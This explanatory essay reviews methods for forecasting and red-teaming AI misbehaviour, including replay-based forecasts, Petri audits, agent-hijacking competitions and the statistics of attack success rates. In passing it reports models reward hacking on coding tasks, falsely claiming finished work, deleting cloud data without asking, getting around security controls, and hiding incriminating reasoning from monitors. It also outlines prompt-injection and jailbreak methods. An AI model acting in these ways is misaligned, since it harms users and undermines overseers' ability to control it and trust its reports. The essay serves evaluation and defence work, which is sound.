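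The result is encouraging, particularly since the two versions came from different models, whose styles could have helped the judge tell them apart. A better judge might succeed where this one failed, although the researchers did try to strengthen it, improving its instructions and the simulator's in turn over eight rounds. They included only tasks for which they had the complete state of the code, and these may be easier to simulate than the rest.

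A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour, so it is more important to check whether the model behaves the same way in simulation as in reality. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about" within the margins of error. The company already knew the model and the tasks, so this is not yet a successful forecast.

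### WildChat as a public substitute

Williams and colleagues tested whether outside researchers could use public conversations in place of ChatGPT's private logs. They used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a log that Zhao and colleagues collected from volunteers in 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with the rates in actual use.

On average, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show a behaviour more often, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for a rough picture of which failures are common, but are weak support for choosing between two similar models.

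Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full written reasoning, because companies keep it private. Some scorers need that reasoning, for example to tell a lie from a mistake. When the researchers hid it from the scorer, the average error for misaligned behaviours in WildChat rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll did a related analysis of five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. In 95% of cases, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an estimate of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Replaying WildChat conversations did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. A replay can therefore reveal a new model's peculiarities even when the old conversations don't show them.

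Sheahan and Carroll consider six behaviours typical of agents, such as promising to continue a task in the background, and report errors about 37 times as large for these as for the others. This is difficult to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all eight misaligned behaviours, since six of the eight are the agent-like ones. They call the errors "raw", so a few rates close to zero may have inflated the ratio. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Even the figures for agent-like behaviours come from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much rarer than in Codex.

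### Why did WildChat agree with Petri?

Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge, by its own standards, whether each response contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight.

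Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.973. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because WildChat is mostly short, everyday exchanges and Petri tests for behaviour that should rarely occur in them.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between replayed conversations and Petri, and don't choose between them. The first is that ordinary conversations may show how safe a model is in general, which also predicts its behavior when the stakes are high. The second is that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or going along with requests too readily. If so, both methods measure general quality, and their agreement provides little evidence about deception or sabotage.

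Release dates may also partly explain why the rankings agree, much as model size does in capability benchmarks. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, so the rankings could agree even if the two tests measure different things. Comparing models of the same age could help check this, as could comparing WildChat scores with Petri's separate scores for deception and for everyday faults.

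The comparison has problems. Some points in the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred those models' names from their release dates. They also worry that an OpenAI judge model may favour other OpenAI models, even though it wasn't told which model had written each response. A repeat with OpenAI's o3 as judge produced almost the same ranking, but it can't rule out this bias because o3 comes from the same company.

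### Who can check the forecasts?

OpenAI developed the method, chose the behaviours, supplied the private data and graded the results with its own model. There appears to be no independent replication on private conversations, which would require access to OpenAI's logs or another large developer willing to test the method on its own logs. Publicly registering the forecasts offers some protection against selective reporting. Williams and colleagues also published rates for every behaviour, which lets readers make their own comparisons, but readers can't inspect the underlying conversations.

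The check after release can't reveal the scorer's mistakes, because the same scorer grades both the replay and the real conversations. If it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast will look perfectly accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. The study tests only whether a replay predicts the scorer's verdicts, and it relies on OpenAI's earlier validation of its graders for the accuracy of those verdicts.

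OpenAI now uses replays routinely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model, by replaying conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI also replayed them with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results, so that flaws in the replay environment would affect both models and largely cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and that false claims of finished work would fall by about 30%. The rates in GPT-5.5's replay differed from those in its real conversations by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

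The company used a significance threshold at which one in ten unchanged behaviours will appear to have changed by chance, and it did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. More importantly, it did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. It had changed the replay software so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritise such checks in future. Published forecasts lose much of their advantage over an ordinary test score if the developer never compares them with the outcome.

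For coding agents, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5 in replays of its employees' tasks, though still rarely. Those actions included deleting cloud data without asking and getting around security controls. Monitoring of the model's real work inside the company showed an increase of similar size. That agreement supports the method, but some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the older model's use. The simulated tools were also less convincing than before. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, it mistook the simulation for real use 42% of the time.

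OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI had identified GPT-5.6 Sol's misaligned behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. If it used the same approach for Astra, some of the drop in flags could reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect, and checking real traffic with the same monitor would show the same drop.

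## What does trial-and-error red teaming find that a fixed set of attacks misses?

The conversations that OpenAI replays come mostly from people who wanted help. Adaptive red teaming instead imitates a persistent attacker, such as someone who wants an AI assistant to leak a password and tries another approach when the first one fails.

### How a campaign works

A red team testing an assistant that reads a user's email first chooses a **goal**, such as getting the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read without telling the user, and decides how to recognise success. A red teamer then makes an **attempt**, for instance by sending the user an email, and studies the assistant's **response**. If the assistant ignores the email or warns the user about it, the red teamer writes a **revision** based on that response. The cycle continues until the campaign meets its **stopping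 rule** or uses up its **budget**, which may be set in attempts, hours or money.

Only the goal, the scorer and the budget stay the same from one model to the next. The attacker revises the prompts based on how each model responded, so two models soon face different inputs.

The stopping rule affects what the result can show. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) had one model rewrite 45 prompts, making up to five attempts at each and stopping at the first confirmed failure. The target, a small model chosen because it was weak, failed on all 45, so the failure rate couldn't show which tasks were harder for it. The number of attempts was more informative, averaging 1.1 for reasoning and tool-use tasks and 2.4 for tasks with detailed instructions.

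### An early demonstration

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while it works for someone else.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks that comes with ready-made attacks. The strongest of these succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time.

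The red teamers developed their attacks on some tasks in a simulated office and measured the success rate on others, so the 81% doesn't come from tailoring an attack to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments. An evaluator who had used only the ready-made attacks would have concluded that hijacking this agent fails about nine times in ten. CAISI doesn't report how many attempts the red teamers needed, so the study doesn't show how much effort the adaptation took.

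CAISI also tested the effect of repeating attacks without changing them. It took five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% because a model's output varies from one try to the next. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, the average after 25 tries would have been almost 100%. At least one task must have been much harder, and CAISI reports a low success rate for stealing files.

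Purpose-built defences have failed in the same way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

### Experts, crowds, competitions and machines

CAISI relied on experts, but evaluators can also pay crowdworkers, hold an open competition or use another model as the attacker. These options differ roughly as follows.

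| Red teamers | Cost | Diversity of attacks | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | high per person | a few people's ideas, including some that need specialist knowledge | low, because another team would have other ideas |
| Paid crowd | a few dollars per attack or less | many people, but quick and repetitive attacks pay best | low, though others can reuse the instructions and pay rates |
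| Open competition | prizes and a platform | wide, until participants start reusing what works | low, because entrants and their skills change |
| Automated attacker | lowest per attempt | narrow if the attacker is rewarded only for success | highest, if all the settings stay the same |

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), was an early test of the paid-crowd approach. In it, 324 crowd workers in the United States talked to chatbots and tried to make them behave badly. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies, chose the more harmful one and continued from there. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per attack, and they produced 38,961 attacks in total.

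About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people. Because pay depended on the number of conversations, some workers reused one insulting request and changed only the group it targeted. The researchers found no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff informally discovered a class of successful attacks missing from the data. Workers and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

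Anthropic had previously found that showing a model 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation made it less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. When Ganguli and colleagues had workers red team the models, those shown the examples were no harder to break than those without them. They suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the workers' conversations. The two studies also measured harm differently, so this is weaker evidence for the value of adapting attacks than CAISI's result.

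In the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used a language model as the attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). The model wrote 500,000 opening questions for a chatbot, and an automatic classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. The attacker hadn't seen any replies when it wrote these questions, so they amounted to a very large fixed set.

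The researchers then trained the attacker by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but it kept exploiting the same weakness, and 78% of its questions now contained the same word. When the researchers penalised it more strongly for departing from its original way of writing, it produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. The humans' questions were more often offensive themselves (36%, against at most 19% for the trained attackers). Perez and colleagues conclude that people and models tend to find different failures, which is a reason to use both.

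### Petri, an automated auditor

Petri, the Anthropic tool whose rankings agreed closely with WildChat's, adapts within a conversation. As *Petri* (2025) explains, a researcher starts with a "seed instruction", which describes, in ordinary language, a situation to create and a behaviour to look for. An auditor model then invents the details, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. It chooses each message based on what the tested model has just done, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deception of the user.

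In Petri's first demonstration, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seed instructions.

Conversations can vary even when the seed instructions are fixed, so two models tested with the same instruction may face situations of different difficulty. Rollback complicates this further because one audit can contain several attempts. The experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) disabled rollback to simplify measurement and limited each audit to 30 auditor turns.

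Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, partly because each one is an average over many seed instructions that weren't designed to provoke the behaviour being scored. It considers comparisons between models more informative. Some early versions of the auditor pushed the tested model into behaviour that was only of interest if it arose naturally, while others stopped after one refusal. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to reduce both problems but says the balance is still imperfect.

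In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues gave a clearer picture of how much such choices matter. For *Audit tools of the trade*, they changed what the auditor received and left the tested models alone. They studied coding agents with four combinations of auditor and tested model, and ran about 20 audits for each condition. The clearest results concerned reward hacking, which here meant cheating on an impossible coding task and which judges scored from 1 to 10.

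When the auditor could read records of how the tested model behaved on a related benchmark, reward-hacking scores rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. When the auditor instead received a real software project for inspiration, scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two combinations already scored near the minimum, so they couldn't show a drop.

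Most of the increase remained when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, without any records. The auditor had apparently learned mainly what sort of situation to create, rather than the tested model's habits. The increase disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently, and neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study. A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor and its instructions as well as the tested model. To repeat an audit, an evaluator needs the same auditor and materials, and must still run it several times.

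### A public competition with 464 attackers

The best recent evidence on human attackers comes from a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran over three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants tried to hijack agents running 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

The organisers built 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved programming and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled part of a single email, file or web page. To succeed, they had to make the agent carry out a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user in its final reply. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

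The paper reports 271,588 attempts in the competition, after the removal of identical attacks on the same model in the same scenario. Its introduction gives a looser figure of more than 240,000, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives more than 250,000. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, rounds up to "more than 272,000".

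Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of all attempts.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap between them is quite different if we count scenarios instead of attempts.

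| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 12,000 | about 19,600 |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Gemini's rate is 17 times as high per attempt but less than three times as high per scenario. The rate per attempt is the share of all participants' tries that worked, including careless first drafts. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one person eventually succeeded, excluding four scenarios that the organisers used in a pilot round.

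Only 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but each model faced thousands of them, and all 13 models failed at least once. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, which is about 60 successes in 12,000 attempts. Even a model that failed on average once in 12,000 attempts would have had a 63% chance of failing at least once in a campaign of that size. Knowing that every model failed therefore does little to help readers tell them apart.

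Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. Participants could reuse an attack with small changes and have each version counted, so the constant rate doesn't mean that they kept discovering new weaknesses. One template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. All 63 versions of it that the researchers identified came from one participant, so the competition might have missed it if that person hadn't entered.

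### Why a success rate is not a frequency

Red teamers revise their inputs until the tested model fails, so those inputs show that a failure exists but not how common it is. Neither rate that Perez and colleagues measured is the one ordinary users would have encountered.

Dziemian argues that a 0.5% success rate is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the 0.5% is the share of attacks that succeed, and most inputs aren't attacks. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 inputs a day and one of them is an attack as effective as the average attempt on Claude Opus 4.5. We should expect about two hijackings a year, whereas applying the 0.5% to all 10,000 inputs would give 50 a day. Two a year may still be unacceptable if one of them empties a bank account, and a determined attacker would try more than once. To estimate the risk, a company needs to know how many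 attacks its agents receive and how effective they are, and a competition can't measure either.

The competition's rules raised its success rates in some ways and lowered them in others. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, information that a real attacker would have to find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. I don't think the rates are an upper bound, because a more skilled or better-paid group might have done better. The requirement to hide the harm lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the competition's conditions in only about half of those cases.

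The results also depend on who takes part and how they are rewarded. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Roughly 50 people had similarly dominated Anthropic's crowd four years earlier. A prize for hidden attacks leads people to look for them, and payment per conversation had encouraged quick, repetitive attacks.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that a model's reputation would not attract or deter attackers. Most models were attacked by between 130 and 160 people, and the researchers found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. The number of attempts still differed between models, so comparing success rates is fairer than comparing how many scenarios were broken.

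### What happens to recorded attacks

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that worked on one model would transfer to others. They selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

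How well an attack transferred depended strongly on which model it had already broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that attacks that break robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. A simpler explanation may be that some attacks are just stronger than others, so only the strongest break a robust model, and those work on weaker models too. The success rates for the Claude Opus 4.5 attacks are rough estimates because there are only 44 of them.

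The collection depends on which models failed, so most of its attacks are ones that worked on weaker models. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 come from successful attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from attempts against Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers also ran the collection on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The collection includes 344 attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these can explain only a small part of the gap. Even if all 344 had worked again, the success rate of the remaining attacks on that model would be about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resisted these attacks better. However, nobody had revised an attack in response to its replies. In CAISI's study, the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% to 81% once someone did that.

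Recorded attacks also become less useful as developers learn to block them. Dziemian reports that AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open models so that they could train defences, while the UK and US government institutes received all the attacks. Gray Swan made only 95 attacks public, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. If a company trains on the attacks it received, a later model may resist them but fail against rewritten versions. Gray Swan hopes to stay ahead of these defences by holding new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

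### When a fixed set of attacks is the better choice

A fixed set of attacks is cheap to reuse. A developer can run 2,679 recorded attacks overnight on every new version of a model, but few could afford to bring back 464 people each time.

Fixed attacks are especially useful for detecting regressions, meaning failures that return or appear after an update. If attacks that failed against the old version succeed against the new one, the developer can look for the cause in the model, because the attacks are the same. If the developer runs two adaptive campaigns instead, a higher success rate in the second might only mean that its red teamers were better or luckier. The developer should still run each fixed attack several times, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks didn't always work again even on the model they had originally broken.

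The two methods also work well together. Red teamers can search for new failures before a release, and the developer can add what they find to the fixed set it runs on every later version. In CAISI's study, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. That improvement was valuable even though new attacks could get around it, because real attackers can copy old attacks as easily as evaluators can.

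## When can attack success rates be compared?

Suppose attackers achieve 65% of their goals against one AI assistant and 40% against another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) argues that published success rates like these often can't support the conclusion that the second assistant is safer, and that running more attacks wouldn't help. Most of the paper's examples concern jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request that it should refuse.

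### What a success rate estimates

Readers usually treat an attack success rate, like a benchmark score, as an estimate of something wider than the test, such as the chance that a skilled attacker could achieve a certain kind of goal. Anyone who calls one model safer than another is making a claim about two such quantities, and the success rates are only evidence for that claim.

That evidence is sound if two conditions hold. It must make sense to compare the estimands, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each success rate must also measure its own estimand well, which they call measurement validity. They explain coherence with a drug trial. If researchers compared the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one, the new drug could look better even if it did nothing. Enrolling more patients would make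 both figures more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

To state an estimand exactly, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion defines which responses count as a success for the attacker.
- The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing.
- The conditions cover what the attacker knows, has and may do.

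An attack on an assistant that reads email might count as a success if the assistant forwards confidential information to a stranger. The goals might be to obtain passwords, invoices and medical records, in proportion to how often thieves look for each. The conditions might be that the attacker can send ten emails but can't see the assistant's replies.

A red team can only approximate this, using a list of goals in place of the distribution and a scorer in place of the criterion. It must also decide how to combine the results of several attempts at the same goal into one verdict.

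Two campaigns can estimate comparable quantities without using the same prompts. For instance, researchers comparing toxic speech in English and French need one definition of toxicity but a different test for each language. Adaptive attackers can send each model different prompts and still estimate the same quantity, such as the share of goals they can achieve in 20 attempts. Identical prompts don't guarantee a fair comparison either, since one of the models may have been trained on them.

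### One response against the best of 392

If each response has a probability *p* of being a success, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* responses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

For an attack that succeeds on 1% of single tries (*p* = 1%), this gives a 98% success rate when the attacker can keep the best of 392 tries (*K* = 392).

In a published comparison, researchers tested their new attack method against another on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model from Meta, and reported success rates of 0.89 for theirs and 0.31 for the other. For each harmful request, they collected 392 responses with their own method, had an automatic scorer pick the most promising one, and had another scorer decide whether it was a success. They collected one response per request with the other method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that 0.89 estimates how often at least one of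 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates how often a single response does. The new method may still be better, but these figures can't show it. A fairer test would also collect 392 responses per request with the other method.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone. They used 160 requests from a study that had compared 17 attack methods, crediting each method with its best result from about 50 tries. As a baseline, that study had sent each request once, unmodified, and reported a success rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words much more randomly, and got at least one successful response for 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%.

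They caution that their scorer wasn't the one used in the original study, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable. The 0.83 may also be too high, because a single mistake by the scorer can make 50 failed tries count as a success. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses at random, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one in 50. Still, the experiment shows that one unmodified try is far too weak a baseline for a method that gets 50 tries.

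The average success rate on a single try isn't enough to predict what happens over many tries. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 requests:

| | Chance of success per try | One try | Best of 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% for 20 requests, 0% for the other 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% for every request | 20% | almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2 13B Chat. As they made its word choice more random, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20%, except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose. Many requests that had almost no chance of succeeding on any one try now had a small chance, which added up over 49 tries.

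Attacks also vary in how reliably they work. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against an application built on GPT-4o. Many almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. An attack that works 1% of the time can still be useful to someone who can retry it many times, but an attacker with only one chance needs a more reliable one.

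The "best" attack can also mean either the best one for each goal or the best single one across all goals. Suppose one attack succeeds on goals 1 to 4 out of ten, and another succeeds on goals 5 to 8. The success rate is 80% if the evaluator picks the best attack for each goal, but 40% if the evaluator picks one attack for all ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found both calculations in the literature under the name "Top-1".

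### When the forbidden request is allowed

The 160 requests also illustrate a problem with validity. The original researchers wrote ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Models complied with many of them at the first attempt, without any attack, and in some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests weren't very harmful, and one request about adult content only asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

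Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. It prohibited political campaigning, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering one request, which asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly violate the policy. They considered seven others borderline and two permitted. Several borderline requests began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully answer yes without producing anything forbidden. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit ban.

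Suppose a scorer counts every helpful answer as a successful attack. A model that refuses exactly what the policy forbids would then have an attack success rate of 20% if all seven borderline requests are violations, and 90% if none are. Chouldechova and colleagues classified the requests by their own reading of the policy, and others may disagree about the borderline cases. But two of the ten requests are invalid even if all seven borderline ones are violations.

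If the requests in a test are invalid, the comparison is unfair even when every model gets the same ones. For example, if the test counts answers to harmless questions about politics as successful attacks, a model that is less helpful and refuses those questions will look safer because its attack success rate is lower.

Comparisons between categories are even harder to interpret. If attacks succeed more often on adult content than on crime, the model may be weaker on adult content, or those requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were samples of what users send, because the rates would then estimate how often the model complies with each kind in real use.

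### How scorer errors create a difference

Even with valid goals and equal numbers of attempts, a scorer can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. For one response per goal, the expected success rate is

E(rate) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate under the success criterion. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the scorer counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. E(rate) is the success rate that the evaluator reports on average.

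In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer judges 80% of the responses from each system correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Scorer's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For System B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60. System B looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the scorer makes different mistakes on its responses. The problem gets worse as systems improve. If the true success rate were 1% for both systems, the measured rates would be about 17% for System A and 31% for System B, and nearly all of the counted successes would be scoring errors.

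Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which such differences occurred. Its scorers often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based scorer gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the scorer, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the models' order.

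*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic scoring on a larger scale. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, had an automatic scorer flag harmful responses, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged ones. According to the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups. The researchers then tested four other scorers on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and these often did little better than guessing. When harmful requests were sent without disguise, one scorer correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

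These were hard cases, because people labelled only responses that the first scorer had flagged. All four scorers would do much better on a complete set with plenty of plain refusals. But a published success rate counts only flagged responses, so mistakes among them matter a great deal. When the researchers reduced each rate to allow for false alarms, the method with the highest reported rate in one comparison fell to last place. That method can collect up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the scorer many chances to make a mistake. The adjustment couldn't account for successes that the first scorer had missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

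If evaluators know a scorer's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true success rate:

α = (rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For both systems in the example, this gives 0.50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides this kind of correction with a confidence interval. Evaluators have to estimate the error rates separately for each system, using responses that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than assessing a single one, because the scorer's error rates may differ between them. In the example, using the average error rates for both systems (TPR 0.83, FPR 0.23) would produce corrected rates of about 38% and 62%, widening the false gap from 14 points to more than 23.

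### Does a red team have to measure anything?

Many red teams don't need to compare attack success rates. If a developer learns that a hidden instruction can make an assistant leak a password, it can start working on a fix without knowing how often the attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and apply their argument only to red teaming that produces rates for comparison.

Engineers who have to choose between two versions of a product this week might also object that a rough comparison is better than none. This is reasonable as long as the comparison is coherent. Chouldechova and colleagues require comparable estimands, so they would reject a comparison of one version's single try with the other's best of 50. But they define validity as a matter of degree. If a team tests both versions with the same goals, number of attempts and scorer, the estimands are comparable, and many measurement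 errors will probably affect both versions similarly.

Scorer errors are also less likely to explain a large difference than a small one. A scorer that is right 80% of the time can move a system's expected rate by at most 20 points in either direction. Apart from chance, its errors can therefore create a gap of at most 40 points between two equally vulnerable systems. If a fix lowers the rate from 70% to 10%, the engineers can be confident that it made the system less vulnerable. If it lowers the rate from 12% to 9%, the new version may only be phrasing its answers in a way that the scorer handles differently.

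Kaur also thinks that critics go too far if they dismiss safety tests as nearly worthless, but would replace the attack success rate as the main measure. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and an 85% chance against an acceptably safe one, so its high success rate barely helps to tell the two apart. If the chance against the safe model were 10%, a success would be nine times as likely with the unsafe model. An evaluator can't tell from the success rate against one model which kind of attack they have, so it helps to run the attack on other models whose safety is better understood.

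### Two system cards from 2026

For readers to compare success rates, a report needs to state:

- what counts as a success, and how the scorer decides
- where the goals came from, and why achieving them would be harmful
- what the attacker knew, and on which models and goals the attacker developed the attacks
- the model's settings and any safeguards around it
- how many goals and attempts there were, and whether the rate counts goals or attempts
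- the scorer's error rates for each model, and the margin of error

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, meet some of these requirements. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for hidden instructions after different numbers of attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, an automated attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios with 200 attempts per scenario. As in CAISI's tests of repeated attacks, a few scenarios must have been much harder than the rest.

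In coding tasks, the success rate was 0% even after 200 attempts. The trade publication VentureBeat contrasted this with the 78.6% rate in computer use and told readers to imagine moving "that same attack" from one setting to the other. But Anthropic had brought in a stronger attacker for computer use because Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had reached 0% against the old one. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% against the old attacker. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects a change of attacker as well as setting.

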